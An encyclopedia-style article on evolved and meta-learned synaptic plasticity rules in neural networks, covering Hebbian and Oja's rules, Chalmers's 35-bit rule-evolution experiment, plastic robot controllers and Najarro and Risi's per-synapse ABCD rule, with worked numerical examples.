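# Evolved and meta-learned synaptic plasticity rules in neural networks

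## Evolution, lifetime learning and the rules that change synapses

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, and connections that carry numbers between them. In most networks, training sets the strengths of the connections, which then stay fixed. A plastic network keeps changing them while it runs, using a plasticity rule, a formula that computes each change, usually from signals available at the connection itself. For decades, people wrote these rules by hand. Starting around 1990, some researchers began using simulated evolution or gradient descent (a method that repeatedly adjusts parameters in the direction that most reduces an error) to try out rules and improve them according to how well the networks that use them perform. This roughly mirrors biology, where natural selection shapes genes, genes build a brain, and the brain's synapses, the junctions between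 its nerve cells, change with experience.

### Neurons, weights and Hebb's rule

A model neuron turns several numbers into one. In the standard formula, which Tyulmankov (2024) sets out in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, neuron i takes the activities x of the neurons that feed it, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve φ:

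yᵢ = φ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ)

The synaptic weight wᵢⱼ sets how strongly neuron j drives neuron i. A positive weight raises the receiving neuron's activity and a negative one lowers it. The curve φ is often the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any weighted sum of inputs into the range from −1 to 1. A neuron with inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.4 and −0.2 has a sum of 0.3 and an output of about 0.29. In a robot, the inputs may be sensor readings and the outputs motor speeds, so changing the weights changes what the robot does.

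In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. The simplest formula for this multiplies the two activities by a small learning rate η:

Δwᵢⱼ = η xⱼ yᵢ

A rule is Hebbian if the change in a connection depends on the joint activity of the two neurons it links. With a negative η, the formula weakens connections between neurons that are active together. It uses no information about the right answer or the network's overall performance. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a network, by contrast needs an error at the output and traces it back to every weight.

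On its own, the plain Hebbian rule is unstable. A stronger connection makes the receiving neuron more active, and the higher activity makes the connection stronger still. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this to the shriek of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. For example, if a neuron has a single input that stays at 1 and no squeezing curve, its output y equals its weight w, and each step adds ηw to the weight. With η = 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 passes 100 after 49 steps. The squeezing curve limits the activity, but the weight keeps growing until the neuron gives nearly the same output whatever its other inputs are.

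Oja's rule, a well-known remedy, subtracts a term that grows with the square of the output:

Δwᵢⱼ = η (xⱼ yᵢ − yᵢ² wᵢⱼ)

In the one-input example, the change becomes η(w − w³). A positive weight below 1 grows, a weight moderately above 1 shrinks, and a weight of 1 stays the same. With many inputs, the sum of the squares of a neuron's incoming weights settles to a fixed value, so one connection strengthens at the expense of the others. Another remedy is decay. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, store a running average of the product of the two activities. This average cannot grow without limit, but it decays to zero when input stops, whereas Oja's rule leaves a silent neuron's weights unchanged. Blynel and Floreano, in *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, multiply Hebbian growth by (1 − w), which stops the growth as the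 weight nears 1. Simulations by Zenke and colleagues suggest that any remedy must act within seconds to minutes, while the best-studied stabilizing process in real neurons takes hours to days. Anyone who searches for plasticity rules must therefore either build in a stabilizer or rely on the search to find one.

### Two nested processes

Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017), in *Born to Learn*, their review of the field, write a learning rule in general as Δw = f(x, θ). Here x stands for the signals that the rule uses, such as the two activities, the present weight or a reward, and θ for a list of fixed coefficients. The weights change during a lifetime, which is the period, often one episode of a task, in which the rule runs. The coefficients change only between lifetimes, and the process that changes them is the outer optimizer. In its evolutionary form the whole procedure runs like this:

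```
choose an initial θ
repeat for many generations:                     (outer process)
    make many slightly different copies of θ
    for each copy:
        give the weights w their starting values
        for each time step of the lifetime:      (inner process)
            read the inputs x
            compute the outputs y from x and w
            act on y
            w ← w + f(x, y, w, any reward; θ)
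        score the lifetime
        throw w away
    move θ toward the copies that scored best
```

The score, such as the distance a simulated animal walked, is the outer objective. Researchers also call it fitness when the optimizer is evolutionary. The procedure above, which tries random perturbations and steps toward the better ones, is an evolution strategy. Older genetic algorithms instead keep a population of bit strings and let the best ones reproduce with mutations.

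In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2023) gave each network a lifetime of 400 trials of 50 time steps each. He ran 500 lifetimes per generation for 1,000 generations, about ten billion time steps in all. He chose evolution because gradient descent would have had to trace the effect of each coefficient back through the 20,000 steps of each lifetime.

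When lifetimes are short, gradient descent can serve as the outer optimizer. The program treats the whole lifetime, including the weight changes, as one long calculation and works out how a small change in each coefficient would have altered the final error. *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks* (2024) describes such a design. In every episode, the weights start from new random values and the rule changes them using a set of training examples. The optimizer then corrects the rule using the error on a separate set of examples, so memorizing the training examples does little to reduce that error.

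Scores also depend on which part of a network's lifetime is counted. Miconi counted only the last 100 trials, so early mistakes did not lower a network's score. Blynel and his co-author scored the whole lifetime, and their plastic networks lost points at the start because they had to build up their weights before they could do anything useful.

### Starting weights, rule and signal

An outer optimizer can set a network's initial weights, the rule that changes them during its lifetime, or the signal that drives the rule. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes experiments that together cover all three cases.

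In one study, simulated animals searched a grid for food. Evolution set their starting (innate) weights, selecting only for the amount of food eaten. During life, backpropagation trained part of the network on a different task, predicting the next sensor reading. Populations that learned to predict found more food than populations that did not learn. The benefit depended on the innate weights, because evolution had selected weights from which learning to predict also improved the search for food. When animals from a population that had evolved without learning received the same prediction training, they got worse at finding food.

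In a 1996 experiment by Floreano and Mondada, evolution set the learning rules for a small wheeled robot's 27 synapses but not their initial strengths. For each synapse, the genome used six bits to specify whether it excited or inhibited, whether it drove the receiving neuron or only modulated it, which of four Hebbian rules it followed and how fast it changed. Every lifetime had a random start, meaning that the synapses began with small random strengths and evolution passed on no weight values for them. The fitness score rewarded fast movement away from obstacles, and the best robots learned to move forward without sticking to walls in fewer than ten cycles of sensing and acting. Their synapses kept changing even after their behavior had stabilized.

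Evolution can pass on behavior without passing on synaptic strengths. The synapses started with random strengths, but the genome set their signs. One robot that the experimenters analyzed always began by backing up until it met an object and then turning right until its rightmost sensors became active. Nolfi and his co-author liken these opening moves to instincts.

The signal that drives learning can also evolve. Nolfi and Parisi (1997) gave a robot two extra output neurons that set targets for its two motor neurons, and a standard formula adjusted the motor weights to bring the motor outputs closer to those targets. The robot had to explore an arena whose walls were sometimes dark and sometimes bright, and its sensors detected bright walls from about 6 cm and dark ones from about 1 cm. Evolution set both the weights that produced the targets and the starting weights of the motor neurons.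 Robots that learned did better than robots that could not. When the experimenters replaced the inherited motor weights with random ones, performance stayed low for life, even though the error between the motor outputs and their targets kept falling. When they instead randomized the weights that produced the targets, learning ruined the ability the robot was born with. Neither set of weights held the skill alone, so it is hard to separate what evolution contributed from what the robot learned through experience.

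*AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) is a recent example of a system that generates its own signal to control plasticity. A small control network receives the main network's internal activity and a signal for right or wrong, then outputs one number that scales every Hebbian change up or down, or reverses it. Controlling plasticity with an additional signal like this is called neuromodulation, after the brain chemicals, such as dopamine, that have a similar effect.

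Many designs combine these elements. In Miconi's design, each connection has an innate weight W and a plasticity coefficient Π, both set by evolution, and a plastic part P that starts at zero and changes with experience and reward. The effective weight is W + Π·P, so Π scales how much the plastic part counts.

### Adapting without changing a weight

A network can also adapt while all its weights stay fixed. This requires recurrent connections, which feed the network's activity back into it at the next time step, so that past events affect present activity. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network on 20,000 episodes of a gambling problem with two levers whose payout chances differed from episode to episode. At each step the network received its last action and the resulting reward. They then froze the weights and tested the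 network on 300 new episodes. It still learned to favor the better lever, with smaller losses than two standard hand-designed algorithms but larger ones than the known optimal strategy. Without the reward input, it performed at chance.

A network with fixed weights can look from the outside as if it learns by plasticity, and the two mechanisms are mathematically similar. A neuron's input is a sum of weights times activities, and either the weights or the activities can store the memory. When Blynel and his co-author evolved both kinds of robot controller for the same tasks, they reported that the two performed similarly overall, but that the plastic networks re-adapted better when conditions changed after evolution had ended. However, on the task that required robots to remember where a reward was, only one of ten evolutionary runs with plastic networks produced robots that succeeded reliably.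 Soltoggio and colleagues interpret a 2003 comparison as showing that fixed and plastic networks performed equally well. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) describes work that Stanley and others published in 2003 as showing that fixed weights did better, and attributes the plastic networks' results to rules that ignored reward.

Plastic networks differ in practice from fixed-weight recurrent networks in how they store information and in which weights the outer optimizer sets. Miconi and colleagues argue in favor of plasticity that a fully connected network of 100 neurons can store information in 10,000 connections, while a fixed-weight network must use its 100 activities both to remember and to compute. The outer optimizer sets every weight in a fixed-weight network, but none of the plastic weights in a network that starts with random ones. Some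 designs combine trained and plastic weights. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) adds fast-changing weights, which start at zero for every sequence, to the trained weights of a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

### What selection for a score leaves open

The outer optimizer uses the score only between lifetimes. The wheeled robot's rules contained activities, signs and rates, but no term for speed or distance from walls. Evolution kept them because they led to fast and safe driving in one arena. In a held-out condition, meaning a task, body or environment that the outer optimizer never used for scoring, the same rules may build behavior that would score well or may build something else, and it takes an experiment to find out which. The answer also bears on a dispute about human evolution. Soltoggio and his co-authors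 note that humans master reading and driving, which did not exist while the species evolved, and conclude that human genes hold recipes for learning a wide range of skills. Some infer that evolution gave humans learning machinery and left their values to experience, so the gap between human aims and reproductive success is weak evidence about AI systems whose weights an optimizer sets directly. Others see the gap as a plain case of an optimizer that selected for one thing and produced agents that want another.

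### Chronology

- 1990: Chalmers, in *The Evolution of Learning*; Bengio and colleagues
- 1993: Nolfi and Parisi
- 1996: Floreano and Mondada
- 2000: Floreano and Urzelai
- 2002: Blynel and Floreano
- 2003: Stanley and colleagues
- 2007: Soltoggio and colleagues, on the evolution of reward-based learning
- 2016: Wang and colleagues, with fixed weights
- 2018: Miconi, Clune and Stanley
- 2020: Najarro and Risi, on random networks with Hebbian rules
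- 2023: Miconi
- August 2024: *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks*
- October 2025: *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*
- April 2026: *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026)
- June 2026: *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*
- October 2026: Levine and colleagues

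## One evolved rule shared by every synapse

The simplest way to evolve plasticity is to give all of a network's connections the same rule and let evolution choose its coefficients. David Chalmers, later a well-known philosopher of mind, did this in 1990 with very small networks and tested the resulting rules on held-out tasks. Orchard and Wang (2016), in *The Evolution of a Generalized Neural Learning Rule*, call his experiment the earliest example they know of. Before him, most researchers who combined evolution with neural networks evolved the weights or the wiring. Any learning during a network's lifetime followed a procedure the researchers had chosen in advance, usually backpropagation.

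### A learning rule in 35 bits

Each of Chalmers's networks had between two and seven inputs, all connected directly to a single output neuron, and one extra input that was always on and served to set a threshold. The output lay between 0 and 1. During its lifetime, a network saw a series of input patterns together with the correct output for each one, an arrangement known as supervised learning. The rule could use four numbers, all of them available at the connection: the input's activity a, the neuron's output o, the correct output t (the training signal) and the present weight w. Chalmers required the rule to be a weighted sum of these four numbers and their six pairwise products:

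Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

Evolution set the ten coefficients k₁ to k₁₀ and the scale k₀, which multiplies the whole sum. Every connection in a network used the same formula and coefficients.

The genome was a string of 35 bits. The first five held the scale: one bit for its sign and four for its size. If those four bits spell the binary number j, the size is 2 to the power j − 9, or zero when j is zero, so it ranges from 1/256 to 64. Each of the ten coefficients took three bits, one for the sign and two for a size of 0, 1, 2 or 4. There are about 34 billion such strings, and one of them decodes as follows:

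```
11011    000 000 000 000 000 000 000    010      110     000
k0 = 4   k1 to k7 = 0                   k8 = -2  k9 = 2  k10 = 0
```

In the first group, the leading 1 means a positive sign, and 1011 is binary for 11, which gives a size of 2² = 4. Only two of the ten terms survive:

Δw = 4(−2ao + 2at) = 8a(t − o)

This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. It changes a weight in proportion to the error, t − o, and only when the weight's input is active. Suppose the input is on (a = 1), the correct output is 1 and the network's output is 0.3. The weight then rises by 8 × 1 × 0.7 = 5.6. With the standard S-shaped output curve, an output of 0.3 corresponds to a weighted sum of about −0.85. If no other weight changed, the new sum would be about 4.75 and the output 0.99. When the same pattern appeared again, the weight would grow by only about 0.07, because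 almost no error would remain. If the correct output had been 0, the first update would have lowered the weight by 2.4.

Chalmers knew that his formula could express the delta rule, and he wrote that this was "not, of course, entirely coincidental". He anticipated the complaint that he had used prior knowledge to steer the search, and answered that a simple and effective rule happens to exist for single-layer networks, so he could allow for it without building an arbitrary code around it. The experiment therefore tests whether selection can pick a good rule out of billions of mostly useless ones, but provides little evidence about whether evolution could invent a learning rule from scratch.

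### Ten runs of evolution

Chalmers prepared thirty linearly separable tasks, so for each one, some setting of the weights gets every pattern right even in a network this simple. In one task, the network had to output 1 whenever its fifth input was on, and in another it had to recognize one particular pattern.

To score a rule on a task, the program created a network with random weights between −1 and 1 and went through the task's patterns ten times, applying the rule after each pattern. It then measured the network's average error on the same patterns and subtracted it from 100%. A network that had learned nothing would score about 50%. The rule's fitness was its mean score over twenty tasks, drawn at random from the thirty at the start of a run. Because the test reused the training patterns, fitness measured how well networks learned those patterns and did not measure how well they handled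 new ones.

Each run began with 40 random genomes. In every generation, genomes were copied in proportion to their fitness, most of the copies swapped stretches of bits with another copy, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping. The best genome passed unchanged into the next generation. Over 1,000 generations, a run covered at most 40,000 genomes, about one in 860,000 of those possible.

At the start, all the rules scored between 40% and 60%. By the end, the best rule of each run scored between 79.2% and 98.3%, with a mean of 92.3%. Even the delta rule reaches only about 98% in ten passes. Touretzky, Elman and colleagues (1991), in *Connectionist Models*, the proceedings in which the paper appeared, printed the coefficients of all ten winners. Multiplied out and simplified, they give eight different formulas:

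| Evolved rule for Δw | Fitness on the run's twenty tasks |
|---|---|
| 8(a − 0.5)(t − o) | 98.3% |
| 4a(t − o) | 98.0% |
| 4(a − 0.25)(t − o) | 97.6% |
| 0.25(4t − 2o − a + 4at − 2ao − 2ot) | 94.3%, 93.2% and 92.9% (three runs) |
| 0.25(4a + w + 1)(t − o) | 89.8% |
| 0.25(t − 2o + wo + wt + 4at − 2ao) | 89.8% |
| a(t − o) | 89.6% |
| (4at − 4ao + 2t − 2ot + wa − 2wo − 2wt)/16 | 79.2% |

Two of the runs found the delta rule. The version a(t − o) scored more than eight points lower than 4a(t − o) because its step size is a quarter as large and ten passes gave it too little time. Three other winning rules also multiply the error by something that grows with the input. The best of these, 8(a − 0.5)(t − o), also changes the weights of silent inputs, by the same amount as those of active inputs but in the opposite direction. Three runs independently found the same untidy formula. Its scores differ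 by up to 1.4 points because the tasks and random starting weights differed, so gaps of that size elsewhere in the table mean little. Chalmers estimated that perhaps a fifth of all runs with these settings would find the delta rule.

At about the same time, Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier, in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, also treated the rule as a function with adjustable parameters and local inputs, and used the same function in many neurons. They wanted biologically plausible rules, and considered both gradient descent and genetic algorithms for tuning the parameters.

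Both groups had to fix the form of the function before the search began, which Chalmers considered a serious limitation. He wrote that evolving backpropagation with his method would require either a very complex genetic code or a simple one designed to contain it. He suggested genetic programming, which evolves formulas as branching structures that can grow. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994) did this in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*. Their best rule outperformed backpropagation on a given set of tasks, though it may have done so because it suited those tasks in particular.

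### How many tasks make a rule general

Chalmers checked for this with the ten tasks that each run had left out. The winning rules scored 91.9% on these tasks, against 92.3% on the twenty used to select them. He then repeated the experiment with fewer tasks in the outer objective, from nineteen down to one, with ten runs for each number he tried.

Fitness on the tasks used for selection stayed near 90% however many there were. Chalmers had expected evolution to do better with a single task. He guessed that one task can be done fairly well in many ways, and that populations get stuck on one of them. Performance on new tasks depended heavily on the number of tasks used for selection. Rules evolved on one task scored 89.7% on it and 53% on new ones, barely above chance. Between one and nine tasks, the score on new tasks was above chance but well below the score on familiar ones. At about ten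 tasks, the two scores were nearly equal.

A rule can work for only one task even though the same formula runs at every connection and the weights start at random. A hypothetical example is the rule Δw = −a, which the genome in Chalmers's experiments can encode. It lowers the weight of every active input, whatever the training signal, until the network outputs 0 for everything. One of Chalmers's tasks has twelve patterns, only one of which requires an output of 1, so the rule would get eleven right and score about 92%. On two of his other tasks, eight of the twelve patterns require a 1, and the same rule would score about 33%.

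A network with this rule changes its weights throughout its life and ends up much better at its task, but it uses nothing from the training signal. The answer "0" was already in the genome, and the weights only needed time to reach it. Such a rule is better described as a stored skill than as a way of learning. Chalmers interpreted his single-task results similarly. He called the evolved mechanisms innate, at least in a weak sense, and compared the weight changes to a developmental process triggered by an expected series of events. He thought that networks evolved on many tasks came closer to the blank slate of empiricist philosophy, since they inherited only a general means of learning.

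Showing that weight changes amount to learning therefore requires evidence from new tasks. The same holds for later work in which networks with evolved rules improve during their lifetimes, because improvement alone is consistent with either learning or weight changes that don't amount to it.

Even the general rules depended on a teacher. In every lifetime, both during evolution and in the final tests, the experimenter supplied the correct output, t, for each pattern. Evolution selected a way of bringing the network's output closer to t. If someone swapped the 0s and 1s in all the training signals, a network using the delta rule would learn the opposite task just as readily. The held-out test measures how wide a range of tasks a network can learn with a given rule when it is given the correct outputs. It doesn't show how an agent comes to have one goal rather than another, because none of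 these networks had to find a goal.

### Letting evolution set the starting weights as well

Chalmers warned against applying his result to biology too quickly. His simulated genomes encoded only a rule for changing synaptic weights, while real genomes also appear to specify much of a nervous system's initial structure. An animal could inherit skills through that structure, which might weaken selection for general learning.

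Hoke (2017), in *Nurturing as Safe Exploration Promotes the Evolution of Generalized Supervised Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Oklahoma, first repeated the original experiment with the same thirty tasks and 35-bit code. Hoke ran evolution thirty times for each number of tasks from one to twenty. Rules that had evolved on more tasks tended to do better on ten new ones. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so the trend was clear, but results varied considerably from run to run.

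Hoke then evolved the starting weights too. Each genome held a separate set of innate weights for every task in the outer objective, at three bits per weight. To measure what these weights contributed, he tested the network with the learning rule switched off. He tested the rule separately by replacing the innate weights with random ones and running it on both the old tasks and new ones.

As the number of tasks rose, the innate weights got worse (a correlation of −0.63) and the inherited learning rules worked better on new tasks (0.61). Learning also added more to the final score when there were more tasks. Chalmers's finding therefore holds even when evolution can also store skills in the innate weights, at least in networks of this size.

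The decline of the innate weights can be explained simply by a harder search. A genome for twenty tasks needed about 300 bits for starting weights and still only 35 for the rule, but evolution had the same 40 genomes and 1,000 generations to find them all. Hoke had predicted the decline because good settings are harder to find when there are more genes to set. With a larger population or more time, evolution might have stored good weights for all twenty tasks. The design also gave each network the right innate weights for the task it was about to face, which an animal born into an unpredictable world would lack.

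Hoke mainly studied the effect of penalizing early mistakes. He compared Chalmers's lenient scheme, which scored a network only after it had finished learning, with a strict one that averaged performance over the network's whole lifetime. He called the lenient scheme "nurturing" because parents similarly protect their young from the results of their mistakes. When only the rule evolved, the two schemes produced no significant difference in how well networks performed on new tasks at the end of their lives, although rules evolved under the strict scheme did better during learning. When the starting weights evolved too, the strict scheme produced better innate weights but rules that generalized less well. Selection for general learning thus depends on how heavily early errors are penalized as well as on the variety of tasks.

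### Constant and changing environments

Chalmers drew a broader conclusion from his experiment. He suggested, in a moral he described as "strewn with caveats", that constant environments tend to produce innate mechanisms and diverse ones tend to produce learning. His own environment was diverse in that a single rule had to serve twenty tasks, and the genome could not encode a separate solution for each. The tasks stayed the same for all 1,000 generations, and each network faced just one of them, so nothing changed during a network's lifetime.

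Soltoggio and colleagues distinguish constant facts from changeable ones. An agent can learn a constant fact about its body or its world, but evolution can also build that fact into the genome, and in a static environment learning speeds up the transfer. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a mechanism for this in 1896, in which learning keeps imperfect individuals alive and selection then favors those born with part of what the others must learn. Evolution cannot do this with facts that change between or within lifetimes, so researchers who want learning to evolve tend to use tasks in which the rewarded behavior keeps changing.

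In one such study, a 2007 simulation of a foraging problem, fitness rose in distinct steps. Soltoggio and his co-authors take this as a sign that evolution first discovers some form of learning and then refines it. They also cite experiments by Ellefsen (2014) in which the frequency of environmental change affected what kind of learning evolved, and they conclude that evolution produces learning matched to the particular changes in the environment. On this view, a rule evolved in a variable environment can still be specialized to a certain pace and kind of change.

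Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, evolved a plasticity rule in stationary and moving simulated agents. How much the agents came to rely on plasticity depended on how much their environment fluctuated and how uncertain it was, and the form of the rule depended on the task. When the fixed connections of foraging agents evolved together with the rule, both the rule's form and its function changed. A plasticity rule may therefore make sense only alongside the fixed connections it evolved with. Chalmers avoided this complication by starting every network from random weights.

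The link between stable environments and innate behavior also has an exception. *Plasticity and evolvability under environmental variability* (2022) describes a simple evolutionary model without neural networks, in which plasticity means that one genotype can produce different traits under different conditions. Plasticity persisted in stable environments as long as there were enough niches and competition took place within each niche. This is probably because an individual that can live in several places benefits from its flexibility even if those places never change. Chalmers's setup was similar in that the tasks differed from one another but the set of tasks stayed fixed.

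### A shared rule without a teacher

Orchard and Wang evolved shared rules for agents that received no correct answers. Each agent moved through a square arena containing ten food items. It sensed only the distance and direction of the nearest item and its own last action, and it could go forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. Its sense of direction was off by an angle of up to 270 degrees either way, which was fixed within a lifetime but differed between lifetimes. An agent could not inherit the right correction because the same genome had to work for all these angles. Fitness was the average amount of food eaten over 32 lifetimes of 3,000 actions each, minus a small penalty for large weights.

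They compared three kinds of agent, all with innate weights set by evolution. The first kind had no plasticity. The second used a Hebbian formula whose five evolved parameters were the same at every connection. In the third, a tiny neural network with its own evolved weights computed each weight change from the current weight, the sending neuron's activity, and the receiving neuron's total input and threshold setting. A second tiny network adjusted the thresholds. Runarsson and Jonsson had used a network as a learning rule in 2000, but theirs received a training signal.

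Agents without plasticity ate well when their sensory error fell within certain narrow ranges and poorly for about half of the possible errors. Both kinds of plastic agent fed about equally well whatever the error was, after a short learning phase at the start of life. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents without plasticity, because Orchard and Wang reset the activity of every neuron after each action, so these agents kept almost nothing from one moment to the next except the copy of their last action. A recurrent network that kept its activity might have inferred the error without changing any weights.

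For the held-out test, the experimenters extended life to 25,000 actions and changed the sensory error every 1,000 actions. No agent had experienced a changing error during evolution. The agent with the Hebbian formula did well at first but stalled after about 13,000 actions, as did the best agents from most of the other Hebbian runs. The agent whose rule was a network kept adjusting and eating to the end, although it had collected slightly less food than the Hebbian agents under the original conditions. Its rule had 38 evolved parameters, compared with five for the Hebbian rule. In an earlier version of the experiment without the penalty on large weights, the weights of such agents had grown steadily throughout life, so their stability in the longer test came partly from that penalty in the outer objective.

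These agents had no teacher, but their target was as fixed as that of Chalmers's networks. They sensed only the nearest food and a copy of their last action, and the changing error altered only the way to reach the food.

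## A separate evolved rule for each synapse in a random network

Chalmers's networks and the Hebbian foragers of Orchard and Wang used the same rule at every connection within a network. Evolution can also give each connection its own rule, which makes the search much larger but lets the rules vary across a network as freely as trained weights do. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved such rules for networks with thousands of connections. Each lifetime began with random weights, and the networks received no reward while they acted. Networks with the evolved rules could drive a simulated car and make a simulated four-legged robot walk, in some cases with leg damage that was not included during evolution. The closest earlier work is a series of experiments from around 2000 with small wheeled robots.

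### Four Hebbian rules in a wheeled robot

In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (2000), Floreano and Urzelai gave a miniature robot a two-stage task. The robot had to switch on a lamp at one end of its arena by driving over a black patch on the floor at the other end, then move to a gray area under the lamp. Each lifetime lasted 500 steps of a tenth of a second. Fitness was the fraction of those steps that the robot spent in the gray area while the lamp was lit, so a robot that never drove over the patch scored zero. The network received readings of nearby objects and ambient light and a simple camera image, but not the reading from the floor sensor that the experimenters used to compute fitness.

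The network had 12 neurons, all connected to one another and to themselves, which makes 144 synapses. Each synapse started with a small random strength and changed at every step by one of four rules. In the formulas, x is the activity of the sending neuron, y that of the receiving neuron and w the present strength:

| Rule | Change in w, before scaling by the learning rate | When it weakens the synapse |
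|---|---|---|
| Plain Hebb | (1 − w)xy | Never |
| Postsynaptic | (1 − w)xy − w(1 − x)y | The receiver is active and the sender is not |
| Presynaptic | (1 − w)xy − wx(1 − y) | The sender is active and the receiver is not |
| Covariance | (1 − w)F if F is positive, otherwise wF, with F = tanh(4(1 − \|x − y\|) − 2) | The two activities differ by more than half the maximum |

The factors w and 1 − w keep every strength between 0 and 1. Each synapse had its own rule in the 1996 robots, but here all the synapses leading into a neuron shared one. Five bits per neuron were therefore enough to specify the rule, the learning rate and the sign of the neuron's outgoing signals. The genome took 60 bits, compared with 720 for a network with inherited fixed weights.

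The best plastic robots reached a fitness of about 0.6, the best fixed-weight robots about 0.5, and a person steering the robot about 0.75. The plastic populations needed 40 generations to match the fitness that the fixed-weight populations reached in more than 100. In a further experiment, an extra gene determined whether each neuron's synapses were plastic or had fixed, inherited weights. The share of plastic neurons in the best robots rose over the generations.

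Urzelai and Floreano, in *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, then tested the robots, which had all evolved among white walls, in new conditions. Gray and black walls reflect less infrared light, so the robot's sensors detect them only at close range. Among these walls, the plastic robots lost some fitness but still completed the task. None of the fixed-weight robots could complete it, and the one whose paths the experimenters plotted got stuck against the walls. When the lamp and the switch moved to random places, the plastic robots lost about 25% of their fitness and the fixed-weight robots about 65%. Both kinds of network were recurrent, so the fixed-weight robots also had a form of memory.

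The plastic controllers also transferred better from simulation to a physical robot. In *Evolutionary Robotics*, Urzelai and Floreano attribute the failures of the fixed-weight controllers to differences between simulated and real sensors. The experimenters also ran the same controllers on the Koala, a larger robot with six wheels and longer-range sensors. There, one of the best plastic controllers averaged a fitness of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for its fixed-weight counterpart.

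These robots needed their synapses to keep changing. When Urzelai and Floreano switched the rules off in one of the best robots, it scored zero in every test, whether they set its synapses to small random values, to the maximum or to the average strengths recorded during a successful run. The strengths shifted markedly when the robot reached the switch and again when it reached the lamp, and each new set produced a different behavior. But if the lamp went out while the robot stood under it, the robot turned on the spot and did not head for the switch again, because no lifetime during evolution had required a second trip. Urzelai and Floreano deliberately avoided the word "learning" for what the robots did, since they had no evidence that the robots acquired new knowledge or skills.

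### The ABCD rule

Najarro and Risi replaced the menu of four rules with a single formula whose coefficients can take any value:

Δw = η (A·pre·post + B·pre + C·post + D)

Here "pre" is the activity of the sending neuron and "post" is the activity of the receiving neuron. A scales the Hebbian part, B and C scale the parts that depend on only one neuron, and D changes the weight by the same amount at every step, regardless of activity. The learning rate η multiplies the sum. Evolution sets all five numbers separately for every connection.

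Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.05 and the coefficients η = 0.1, A = 0.5, B = −0.2, C = 0.1 and D = 0.02. At one step, the sending neuron has an activity of 0.8 and the receiving neuron 0.5:

```
A · pre · post  =  0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5  =  0.20
B · pre         = -0.2 × 0.8        = -0.16
C · post        =  0.1 × 0.5        =  0.05
D                                   =  0.02
sum                                 =  0.11
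change in w     =  0.1 × 0.11       =  0.011
new w           =  0.05 + 0.011     =  0.061
```

If the receiving neuron's activity had been −0.5, the sum would have been −0.39 and the weight would have fallen to 0.011. If both neurons had been silent, only D would have contributed to the sum, and the weight would have risen by 0.002.

The ABCD rule's formula does not include the current weight. Unlike Oja's rule, it therefore has no built-in limit on weight growth, and a connection with a positive D grows indefinitely if both its neurons stay silent. Najarro and Risi rescaled the car's weights to keep them between −1 and 1, but let the walking robot's weights grow without limit.

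Each plastic connection had five coefficients, so the robot's network, with 12,288 connections, had 61,440 coefficients, and the car's, with 91,328, had 456,640. Evolution set these coefficients but not the connections' starting values. Chalmers's whole rule, by contrast, fitted into 35 bits. Risi and another colleague later tested whether networks with fewer, shared rules generalize better.

### Searching for the coefficients

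The outer optimizer was an evolution strategy. Its current list of coefficients, h, starts with random values between −1 and 1. In each generation it scores n noisy copies of the list and then updates h:

h ← h + (α / nσ) · Σᵢ F(h + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

Here, εᵢ stands for the random numbers drawn for copy i, one per coefficient, and σ sets the size of the noise. F is the copy's score, and α sets how far the list moves. The list shifts in the direction of each copy's noise, and shifts further for copies with higher scores.

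For example, suppose a search has one coefficient and two copies, with h = 0.5, σ = 0.1, α = 0.2 and random numbers of +1 and −1. The copies then have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first scores 1.2 and the second 1.0, the sum is 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. The factor in front of the sum is 0.2 / (2 × 0.1) = 1, so h rises by 0.2 to 0.7. With thousands of coefficients, every copy changes all of them at once, so very little can be learned about any one of them from a single score. The search therefore relies on averaging over many copies and generations. Najarro and Risi used 200 copies per generation for the car and 500 for the robot.

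Each lifetime began with new random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, so coefficients that worked only from certain starting weights would score well in some lifetimes and badly in others. For comparison, Najarro and Risi used the same strategy to evolve networks with fixed weights, applying the noise directly to the weights.

### Driving a car from pixels

The first task was CarRacing, a standard test in which a program receives a top-down view of a simulated track and controls a car's steering, acceleration and braking. The score rises as the car covers new sections of track and falls slightly with every frame. Each track is randomly generated.

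The best plastic network averaged 872 ± 11 over 100 drives, each with new random weights, and the best fixed-weight network averaged 711 ± 16. In earlier work, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, had reached 865 ± 159, and the best system at the time had reached 914 ± 15. The task is usually considered solved when the average exceeds 900, so the plastic network came close but did not solve it.

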